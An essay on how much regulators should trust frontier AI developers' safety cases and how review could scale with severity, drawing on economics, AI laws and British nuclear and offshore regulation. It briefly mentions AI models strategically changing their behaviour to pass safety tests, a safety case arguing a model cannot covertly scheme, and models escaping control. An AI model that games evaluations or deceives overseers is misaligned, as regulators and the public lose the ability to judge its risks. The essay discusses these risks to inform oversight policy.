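# How much regulators should defer to AI developers' safety cases, and how review should vary with severity

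## What a safety case is and what it means to defer to one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it, usually before a large decision such as whether to build, license or release the system, and an internal committee, a hired auditor or a government regulator reviews it. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and engineers now write safety cases for oil platforms, railways, military aircraft and self-driving cars. Since 2024, AI companies and governments have taken up the idea for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

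Safety cases shift work from the regulator to the developer. Under the older approach, the regulator wrote design rules and the company followed them. After a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to think about the safety of their systems as a whole. With a safety case, the developer chooses the methods and must show that they are good enough. The developer therefore writes the argument, and it both knows the most about the system and has the most to gain from a favourable answer. A regulator defers to the developer when it accepts the safety claim without independently checking it, and it can do so to a greater or lesser degree.

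### The four parts

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope is the set of conditions under which the case holds: what the system is, who can use it, and how long the conclusions stand. Objectives are the requirements that define "safe enough", ideally as a number. Arguments are the claims that connect the evidence to the objectives, and the evidence may be test results, expert judgements, mathematical models or records of procedures. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The developer has to argue that the system is safe enough, so neither a list of good practices it followed nor a folder of test results makes a safety case.

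Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model to show how the parts fit together. The model has a trillion parameters, and anyone with a free online account can use it. An AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The case's scope includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once the model exceeds that buffer, the developer must write a new case.

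The objective is that the system poses no unacceptable risk, and the sketch has a figure for this: risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event killing 1,000 or more people is at least one in ten million (10⁻⁷). To show that the risk is lower, the developer makes what the field calls an inability argument, that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The developer breaks that claim down into red lines, which are dangerous capabilities the model must not have, and offers evidence that the model crosses none of them. The evidence consists of

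- a report on how the developer identified the risks,
- the results of consulting experts on where the red lines should lie,
- the capability tests, with their scripts and results,
- a report from outside red-teamers, people who try to make the system misbehave,
- a forecast of how far later enhancements could raise the model's capabilities.

Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound. Establishing a rate below one in ten million a year from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million system-years without such an event. The figure therefore has to come from an argument that a model which fails a certain set of capability tests has less than a 10⁻⁷ yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. A reviewer cannot confirm that inference by running the same tests again.

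The inability argument also stops working once a model acquires dangerous capabilities. Its developer must then argue that safeguards contain the model, that it reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have judged it safe. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting any of these arguments.

A safety case can fail because its objectives are unclear, whatever its tests show. Google DeepMind's published case for Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the model could not cause "severe harm" by covertly pursuing its own aims, but did not define the term. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by six outside reviewers, had to supply a definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

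A safety case concerns a single system, whereas a safety framework is a company's standing policy for all its frontier systems. A framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company will test for, the thresholds that trigger extra precautions, and the precautions themselves. Sixteen companies committed in 2024 to publish one. In a safety case, the developer must show that it followed its framework and explain why doing so makes the risk acceptable, including why the thresholds are set where they are. A regulator that accepts "we followed our framework" as sufficient has deferred to the developer on the thresholds as well as on the test results.

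Industries use the term "safety case" differently. ONR, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, applies it to all the documentation a company uses to demonstrate safety. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have adopted the name without much of the method. In aerospace, they point out, an engine is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout development, and testing is only one step. The AI cases they surveyed mostly start from a finished model and rely on tests that found nothing alarming. If this criticism is right, a regulator who reads such a case closely will still learn little about how the developer built the system.

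### The ladder of deference

A regulator may only receive the case, or it may check that the case is complete, examine a sample of it, re-analyse its evidence or run its own tests. It may also forbid release until it has accepted the case. These steps run roughly from most to least deference, but the regulator always takes something on trust.

A regulator that only receives safety cases trusts the developer on every point of substance. Buhl and colleagues think this could be useful as an interim measure, because officials can gain experience reading cases before they get enforcement powers. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, takes a similar initial approach. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain powers to verify their claims.

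Checking for completeness is a modest step up. In *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, Dallas (2022) tells British nuclear inspectors to ask at the outset whether a submission is comprehensive, coherent, consistent and sufficiently detailed, and not to be shy of rejecting one that fails to demonstrate safety. A submission that passes this check may still be false, and the people who wrote it may not understand their system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence of that understanding, but they argue that haste and AI-generated documents now weaken the inference.

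Nuclear inspectors normally sample a submission because, as Dallas notes, it is seldom possible or necessary to assess all of it. The inspector reviews the main claims broadly and then concentrates on whatever is most significant, novel or uncertain. One technique is the "deep thin slice", in which the inspector follows a narrow matter through several layers of references to its technical basis. An inspector who is short of time should take fewer samples and examine each just as thoroughly. When checking the plant against its paperwork, the inspector should choose the samples, so that the company cannot steer attention to its best work.

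Inspectors take everything outside the samples on trust, along with some spoken assurances. Dallas's rules for these assurances are about as close as a regulator comes to written rules for deference. An inspector may accept an assurance without documents on any of several grounds, for example that the case would stand without it, that it is a plain matter of fact, or that the person giving it is competent and authorised to do so. The inspector must then record the name of whoever gave the assurance. If the matter is central to the case, the company must produce evidence.

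Drug regulation has the clearest examples of re-analysis. Statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) obtain the raw trial data from the company and check whether they can replicate its findings (Turner 2005, *Correction/Clarification about FDA Review Documents*). FDA reviewers also typically check the original trial protocol to make sure the company did not pick its hypothesis after seeing the results. European regulators have traditionally worked from less data. *Deficiencies in the transfer and availability of clinical trials evidence* describes submissions that contain mainly aggregate results from the applicant's own statistical analysis. *Clinical trials raw data pilot* (Rueckbeil 2024) explains that the European Medicines Agency still did not receive raw data by default in 2024, though it could ask for them. The agency has since called its pilot of patient-level analysis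 a success. Re-analysis can expose miscalculation and selective reporting, but the company still ran the trial, and the regulator trusts that the data are genuine and that the trial measured the right thing.

A regulator that runs its own tests still depends on the developer for access, though no longer for data. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by voluntary arrangement, and *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. The tester also has to assume that the version tested matches the version on sale, and that the results will carry over to ordinary use. The second assumption is weak for AI. Alex Mallen of the research organisation Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*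 (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Buhl and colleagues add that a model may strategically change its behaviour to pass.

Requiring acceptance before release gives a regulator the power to block the release, but it does not determine how closely the regulator examines the safety case. British offshore law has such a requirement. *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) issued in 2006, states that HSE must accept a case before an installation can operate. Companies also had to notify HSE of their designs earlier, and HSE considered those notifications without formally assessing or accepting them. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* retain acceptance, defining a "current safety case" as one that the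 competent authority has accepted.

A regulator's power to refuse a safety case is separate from how closely it checks one. A regulator with that power might accept cases after a quick read, so that its approval adds little to the developer's own judgement. Another might test a model thoroughly but have no means of stopping its release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, raised this second problem in response to an American proposal for government review before release, arguing that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Even a regulator that checks closely and can refuse must trust the developer to keep the system within the scope the regulator accepted. Dallas warns inspectors that the real plant may differ from the one in the documents.

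### What severity can change

Severity is how much harm would follow if the safety claim were false, regardless of how likely that is. Safety engineers define risk as the combination of severity and likelihood, so systems with the same calculated risk can differ greatly in severity. For example, a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of killing 1,000 people and a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of killing one person both come to 0.0001 expected deaths a year.

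Irreversibility, by contrast, is the degree to which a harm, or the decision that allowed it, cannot later be undone. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. That was severe, but the owners could get their machines running again. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies, whether or not any harm follows. The Commons committee therefore lists safeguards for irreversible release and the power to halt deployment as separate gaps in British law.

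Calls for "more" review of severe risks can mean at least four things. One is a higher standard of proof, where the regulator requires stronger evidence before accepting a claim. Barrett and colleagues describe a massive increase in the rigour and evidence needed to move from everyday reliability to that of aviation. A second is deeper review, where the regulator checks more of the case or checks it more rigorously. The International Atomic Energy Agency requires national regulators to match their review to a facility's radiation risks.

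Severity can also change who decides. ONR expects nuclear companies to match their approval process for safety documents to the documents' safety significance. The Commons committee goes further and holds that a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society should accept. Google DeepMind has itself written that society should judge whether a given harm counts as severe.

Severity can also change the conditions attached to a decision. A regulator might allow release for a few specific applications, set an expiry date, or require the developer to fix a weakness before release.

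A regime can be strict on one of these and lax on another. For example, a regulator could demand proof that the yearly risk is below 10⁻⁷ and then take the developer's word that it is. That would combine a very high standard of proof with complete deference.

### The two errors and the four views

A regulator can accept an unsafe system or block a safe one. Suppose that, on the evidence, the probability that the system is unsafe is *p*. Let *H* be the harm from accepting it if it is unsafe, and *B* the benefit lost by blocking it if it is safe. Accepting has an expected cost of *pH* and blocking an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*, so accepting is the better choice only when

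*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the regulator can tolerate a 1% chance that the system is unsafe. If it is 999 times the benefit, the regulator can tolerate a 0.1% chance. This is the simplest reason to require stronger proof when the potential harm is more severe. The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, though, and a regulator that copies the estimate from the developer's case isn't protected against the developer's mistakes.

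The formula above also breaks down at extreme severity. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, its severity would appear to be infinite, and no such model could pass. British safety law avoids this problem with the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the company keeps reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

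Lawmakers risk a similar pair of errors when they decide how much review to require. Singer and colleagues describe AI policy as a choice between acting early, which may entrench rules that do not work, and waiting, which may leave society exposed to serious risks.

There are four main views on how far regulators should defer. The first is that they should rely mostly on the developer, which knows the system best and can change its methods fastest. Supporters of public assessment want a government body to examine and accept the case before the developer may release the system. Others would give this work to accredited outside reviewers, an approach similar to the voluntary pledge to use independent auditors or evaluators that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed in September 2026. The fourth view is that regulators should set the depth of review for each system according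 to the severity of the possible harm, the system's novelty and the developer's track record.

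## The case for relying on the developer

A company that has trained a frontier model knows which methods it tried, which tests it ran and what its engineers still worry about. A regulator learns these things only when the company shares them. Buhl and colleagues expect much of this gap to last. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to build their own expertise, but developers still have more information and get it earlier. Some of what their staff know is also tacit, which makes it hard to obtain through disclosure requirements.

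Developers' methods also change faster than lawmakers can write rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses the bill to show how quickly such a threshold can become outdated. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model that does better when it has more computing time to work through a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

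Supporters of this view also think that developers should have to show that their systems are safe. Buhl and colleagues consider this efficient because developers tend to have more money and expertise than regulators. Developers can also adopt new methods as soon as they can justify them, whereas a company that has complied with a fixed rule has little reason to invent anything better.

Safety cases also have drawbacks, and Buhl and colleagues find neither safety cases nor rules clearly better in the abstract. Rules are usually public and short, so outsiders can see whether a regulator enforces them, whereas a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret. Companies often find it cheaper to show that they followed a rule. Reviewing a safety case takes officials more time and relies on their judgement, so a weak case may pass. The comparison supports having the developer write the argument,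 but it gives the regulator no reason to review it lightly. Buhl and colleagues also list, as a condition in favour of safety cases, that only a handful of companies build frontier models. If anything, this supports closer review, because a regulator would have few cases and could read each one promptly and thoroughly.

### Regulating the company's procedures

A regulator can leave technical choices to a company and still require it to make them carefully. Most safety rules either prescribe equipment and methods or set a limit on results. Under management-based regulation, the government instead requires each company to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow it. Food processors, for example, have to find the points in production where contamination could occur and set up checks there. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and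 the political scientist David Lazer thought this approach most useful where companies differ too much for a single rulebook and officials cannot easily measure the results. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions, because its methods are varied and nobody can directly observe a one-in-ten-million yearly risk.

Ball and Ramakrishnan apply similar reasoning to AI. They suggest that a law could cover any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, and that it should address the company's activities as a whole. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory.

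Some risks do not come from any single model. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also have a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with that knowledge, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. A regulator that reviewed a separate safety case for each model could miss all of these risks.

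Supervising the company would also spare the regulator from deciding what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to other software. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found, and whenever they make a decision likely to increase the risk substantially. They warn against triggering regulation when a company discovers a dangerous property, because that would give companies a reason not to look for one. The public currently depends on companies to look for such properties, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that to continue even if regulation and independent testing expand.

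A company could try to avoid such a law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. Dangerous capabilities could also spread to companies well below the spending threshold, and they admit that they have no very good answer for regulating those.

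Their proposal to regulate companies rather than models does not settle how far regulators should trust those companies. It leaves open whether covered companies should face only disclosure requirements or something closer to the constant inspection of nuclear power plants.

### When to let a biased expert decide

Economists have a standard model of when someone who lacks information should leave a decision to a biased expert. Wouter Dessein developed it in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), building on *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. Dessein wrote about managers and subordinates, but the model also fits a regulator and a developer.

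Suppose the right amount of freedom for a release is a number *x* between 0 and 1, where 0 means the tightest restrictions the evidence could justify and 1 means the loosest. The developer knows *x*. The regulator knows only that every value is equally likely, and its loss is the square of the distance between the decision and *x*. The developer would choose *x* + *b*, where *b* is its bias toward more freedom.

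If the regulator delegates, the decision is always wrong by *b*, so the loss is *b*². If the regulator decides without any information, its best choice is the midpoint, ½. The average squared distance between ½ and a random point on the scale is 1/12, or about 0.083. Delegating is therefore better when

*b*² < 1/12, or *b* < 0.29 approximately.

Even a developer that always takes more freedom than it should, by a quarter of the whole scale, does less damage on average than a regulator who guesses.

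The regulator could also ask the developer for advice and then make the decision itself. Crawford and Sobel showed that this works badly when the regulator cannot check the advice. The regulator knows that the developer exaggerates and discounts what it hears, so the developer exaggerates more to compensate, and precise claims lose their credibility. With a bias of 0.1, the developer can credibly convey only whether *x* is above or below 0.3, and the regulator chooses 0.65 if it is above and 0.15 if it is below. (A developer at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between those two choices, so it has no reason to lie.) The regulator's average loss is about 0.031, against 0.01 if it had delegated the decision. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the advice conveys no information.

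Dessein found that, in this version of the model, a decision-maker does better by delegating the decision than by listening to advice whenever the advice carries any information. For a regulator that cannot check a safety case, this is a strong argument for letting the developer decide rather than reading the case and adjusting for the developer's optimism.

Severity alone leaves the threshold at 0.29, because making every mistake 100 times as harmful would increase both losses 100-fold. But severity matters if the regulator can pay for a review that reveals *x*. If the review costs *c* and harm increases by a factor of *s*, review is better than delegation when *s* × *b*² > *c*, so even a small bias justifies an expensive review if the stakes are high enough.

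The model also treats a release that is too free as no worse than one that is too restricted by the same amount, which describes catastrophes poorly. It assumes that the regulator knows *b*, but in practice the regulator would have to estimate it, perhaps from industries such as banking, where outsiders have compared companies' own risk figures with independent ones.

### Evidence that the regulator can check

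Crawford and Sobel's expert can only make claims that the listener can't verify. A developer can also hand over test logs, code or access to the model, and the regulator can catch lies about these. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed how much difference verifiable evidence makes.

If a test has ten dangerous tasks and the regulator can verify any result that a developer submits, a developer whose model completed none of the tasks will submit its result. The regulator can then infer that a silent developer's model completed at least one, so a developer whose model completed exactly one will also submit its result, to avoid looking worse than it is. The same logic applies to two tasks, then three, and so on, until only a developer whose model completed all ten has nothing to gain by disclosing its result.

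This supports deference more than the advice model does, because a regulator could learn a great deal from developers while verifying only some of what they submit. But the regulator has to know that the test took place. If some developers never ran it, a developer with a bad result can stay silent and appear not to have run it either. A regulator can prevent this by making certain tests compulsory or by requiring developers to list every test they ran.

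After a few spot checks against the logs, a regulator may have good grounds to trust the test results in a safety case, but much weaker grounds to trust the yearly chance of catastrophe that the developer infers from them. The regulator has no log to compare with that conclusion.

### Harm that the company cannot pay for

The delegation model takes the developer's bias as given, but the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives a reason to expect that bias to grow with severity. The paper compares making companies pay for the harm they cause with regulating them in advance. Liability works better when companies know more than officials about their own risks, and it is cheaper to run because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, or when the victims are unlikely to sue.

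A company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a precaution would remove a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $500 billion. The precaution is worth $5 billion to society, but to a company with $20 billion in assets it is worth at most $200 million, which is 1% of those assets. If the disaster would cost $10 billion instead, the company and society would both value the precaution at $100 million. In general, once the harm *H* exceeds the company's assets *A*, the company's stake is the fraction *A*/*H* of society's.

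Supporters of deference reply that the largest AI developers, which are worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, could pay in full for most accidents. Courts could also hold developers to what they wrote in their safety cases. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use a safety case after the fact to judge whether a developer was negligent in releasing a model, which would give the developer a reason to write an honest one. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms and allowing California's attorney general to seek damages.

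Insurance could cover losses that a company couldn't pay for itself, and an insurer with its own money at risk would want to inspect the company's precautions. But a company gains little by insuring against losses so large that bankruptcy would spare it from paying them, so without a legal requirement it will tend to buy too little cover. Insurers also have limited funds and no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

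Reputation can discipline a company sooner than a court can, and for failures that no victim could prove. Companies also have a reason to avoid small harms, since customers can leave after an embarrassing incident. But the most a company can lose through its reputation is its future profits, which are already part of its market value, so lost customers and legal damages both come out of the same limited total. These arguments make deference reasonable for harms that a developer could survive and pay for, but they do little to support it for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

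### The view in law

California, New York and the European Union all rely on developers to assess their own frontier models. Developers report to the authorities, which can act against them but do not approve each release.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places most of its duties on "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or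 a model's escape from control.

The developer chooses its own thresholds and precautions, and the attorney general can sue if the developer does not follow them. The developer can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, though it may withhold details to protect trade secrets or security.

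The text of SB 53 contains no right to inspect a company's records or test its models, although Singer, Bateman and colleagues wrote that the act gives government bodies powers to verify companies' claims. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. In the terms of the delegation model, it receives mostly advice and little evidence that it can check. The act does make lying riskier, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees responsible for managing such risks who report a serious danger. But the prohibition exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it offers no remedy for honest overconfidence.

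New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's law. It creates an office, funded by large developers, within the state's Department of Financial Services and lets that office add reporting requirements by rule. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop or release a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and does not need the office's approval. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that both state laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge, because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome.

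In both states, severity determines which risks the law covers. It has no effect on how closely officials check a developer's assessment.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to notify the European Commission and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Most of these providers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice on how to comply. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before placing it on the market. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, add that signatories should have independent evaluators test each new frontier model unless it is similar to one already judged safe. The Code recommends giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days of access before release.

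The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the AI Act allows it to demand documents and information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. The AI Office can use this power to assess compliance when the documents are insufficient (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*) or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It intends to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those are not enough.

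A company that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies. According to official guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, such companies may receive more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about their methods. In effect, a developer can earn some deference by following procedures that the AI Office already understands.

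| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on each new model | Public, no later than release | Public, no later than release | Signatories send it to the AI Office before the model goes on the market |
| Risks from internal use | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Summary every three months, or on another schedule the office agrees to | Largely outside the Act before a model goes on the market |
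| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Signatories report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Power to demand evidence or test a model | None in the act | None in the act, though new rules could require more reporting | Yes |
| Power to block or withdraw a model | None in the act | None in the act, beyond the duty to file a disclosure statement | Can request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it |
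| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |

In California and New York, a developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours about any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The claim that European law has a gap on internal use rests on an analysis by the lawyer Stijn Huijts, who argues that the AI Act generally doesn't cover research models or tests before a market launch. The two state laws therefore give officials some information about the period before launch, when the stronger European powers may not apply.

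The penalties vary widely in how much they could change a developer's incentives. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that California treats as large, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out the European maximum, which would be at least 3% for the same company. Both state laws leave companies' other legal duties in place, so victims can still sue under ordinary liability law, but New York's law gives them no new right to sue.

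If a provider offers a model only through its own servers, the European Commission can ask it to switch the model off. Even the Commission loses that option once the provider has published the weights, and the only safety judgement made before release may then have been the developer's own.

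## The case for public assessment before release

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so supporters of public assessment want a public body to decide before release. One of their arguments is that a developer isn't entitled to accept the risk on other people's behalf. Unlike customers who buy a risky product, people who would die in an engineered pandemic never agreed to the release of the model that helped cause it, and they couldn't have avoided the risk by declining to use it. The developer may know better than anyone how large that risk is, but deciding whether to take it requires a judgment about how much weight other people's lives should carry, which technical knowledge of the model doesn't provide. A developer that sets its own limit, such as a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, makes that judgment for everyone exposed to the risk.

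Although regulators are also unelected, ministers can dismiss their heads, legislators can question them and courts can overturn their decisions. The public has no such means of holding a company's safety committee to account. This argument is weaker across borders, because a model released in California could harm people in other countries, to whom an American agency does not answer.

The other argument is that a developer will make a better case if the reader can refuse it. Suppose that a refusal would cost the developer *D* in lost sales, and that gathering stronger evidence would lower the chance of refusal from *r*₁ to *r*₂. The stronger evidence is then worth up to

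(*r*₁ − *r*₂) × *D*

to the developer. If a refusal means a 30-day delay at $10 million a day, and better evidence cuts the chance of refusal from 40% to 10%, the developer should be willing to spend up to $90 million on it. If the regulator has no power to refuse, *D* is zero and so is the incentive. The incentive also disappears if the regulator can refuse but reads too superficially to tell strong evidence from weak, because *r*₁ and *r*₂ are then equal. Supporters of public assessment therefore need a regulator with both the power and the skill, and British offshore and nuclear regulation are two attempts to combine them.

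### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988 the night shift on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded. The fire ruptured pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to other platforms, and fuel from the pipelines fed the blaze. The disaster killed 167 people, most of whom died from inhaling smoke.

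The government asked a Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry. He found that the platform's system for telling one shift what another had taken apart had broken down, and that the operator, Occidental, had not prepared properly for a major emergency. A government inspector had visited in June and raised no concerns. Cullen judged such inspections too superficial to be much use in testing safety. The inspectors belonged to the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, and they worked from detailed equipment rules that did not require anyone to consider how the whole platform might fail.

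Cullen's 1990 report recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Its central recommendation, according to HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*, was that the operator or owner of every installation should have to prepare a safety case and submit it for acceptance. Cullen thought a safety case was mainly for the company to assure itself that its operations were safe. Showing this to a regulator was secondary, though he thought the workforce and the public could legitimately expect it.

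The first regulations took effect in 1993, and existing installations had until late 1995 to obtain acceptance or stop operating. Explaining what had prompted the change, Barrell (1992), the head of HSE's new offshore division, wrote in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that experience worldwide suggests it often takes a major accident to make industry and government notice the gaps in their controls.

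### How an offshore case gains acceptance

The operator of a new production platform first notifies the regulator of the design, while changes are still fairly cheap. It then writes the safety case, which must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, assess the risks and show that the operator's equipment and management will control them. The operator must consult the workers' elected safety representatives.

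The operator submits the case through an online portal to the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, which HSE's *Safety Cases* describes as a partnership between HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator. Officials draw up an "assessment instruction". The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2022) gives those who receive the instruction ten working days to say whether they agree with it. Specialists in subjects such as fire, structures and wells then compare the case with HSE's published assessment principles. They send questions and objections to the operator, which can supply more evidence or revise the case.

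If the answers satisfy the regulator, it accepts the case. HSE deliberately says "accept" rather than "approve". Acceptance means the operator's approach should control the risks if carried out as described. It does not guarantee that the platform is safe, and the operator remains legally responsible.

Once its case is accepted, the operator is legally required to follow the procedures in it. Material changes to the case must be accepted before they take effect, as Oil and Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* explains, though *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* allow some smaller revisions without acceptance. The operator must also review the whole case thoroughly within five years of its first acceptance. Under the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Thorough Review Inspection Guide*, inspectors rate how well companies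 do this and decide whether any breach calls for enforcement.

An AI regulator that copied this procedure would have trouble handling material changes, because developers adjust their models constantly, while a platform may go years between major alterations. Requiring acceptance for every adjustment would soon create a very long queue. But if few adjustments needed acceptance, the accepted case would soon describe a model that no longer existed.

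### Nuclear cases and the reasonably-practicable test

A nuclear accident could harm far more people than a fire on an offshore platform, yet Britain still leaves the company to write and own its safety case. Most nuclear site licence conditions set goals and let the licensee decide how to meet them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes the licensee as responsible for safety. ONR's *Safety cases* guides inspectors on who should own a case as well as what it should contain. ONR's principle is that the people in the company who are directly responsible for safety should own the case, so a licensee cannot buy one from consultants and file it away.

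The licensee's own nuclear safety committee must consider the most significant proposals before they reach the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR's inspectors then assess a sample of the submission and compare what they find with ONR's published Safety Assessment Principles. A large project has hold points, such as the start of construction or the first loading of fuel, which the licensee cannot pass without ONR's permission. High severity therefore adds more stages and specialists, but the licensee must always make the safety case itself.

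This kind of review can change a design. In 2009 British inspectors examining the EPR, a French reactor, objected that the computer systems for running the plant were too closely linked to those for protecting it. French and Finnish regulators shared the concern. EDF and Areva, the companies behind the reactor, revised the design and added a backup that did not depend on computers. The whole British assessment took about five years, which would be a very long delay for a company that releases several AI models a year.

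Inspectors also have to decide when a plant is safe enough. They apply the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. A court explained the test in 1949, in a case about a coal miner's death. If *C* is the cost of a precaution, *B* the value of the harm it would prevent and *F* the factor, greater than 1, at which the cost becomes grossly disproportionate, the company may refuse the precaution only when

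*C* > *F* × *B*.

The factor *F* rises with the risk. British law does not fix its value, but nuclear officials told the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B power station that it might be about 2 where the risk to the public was low and about 10 where it was high.

A precaution that lowers the yearly chance of a £1 billion accident from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 prevents £90,000 of expected harm a year, or £2.7 million over 30 years. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to £2.7 million on it. With a factor of 2, the company must pay up to twice that, or £5.4 million, and with a factor of 10, up to £27 million.

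In a criminal trial under the main British safety law, the company has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation also wants the total yearly chance of accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people to be below one in 100,000, and ideally below one in ten million. A licensee that gets below the lower figure must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

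ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* puts cost-benefit analysis in an appendix. Inspectors first ask whether the company has followed good practice that the industry already recognises, and calculations can support that judgement but not replace it. AI developers could not rely on either part of the test with much confidence, because they have few established practices to compare themselves with and nobody can calculate how much a given safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Developers would still have to explain why they left out a safeguard they could afford.

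### Whether these regimes prevent accidents

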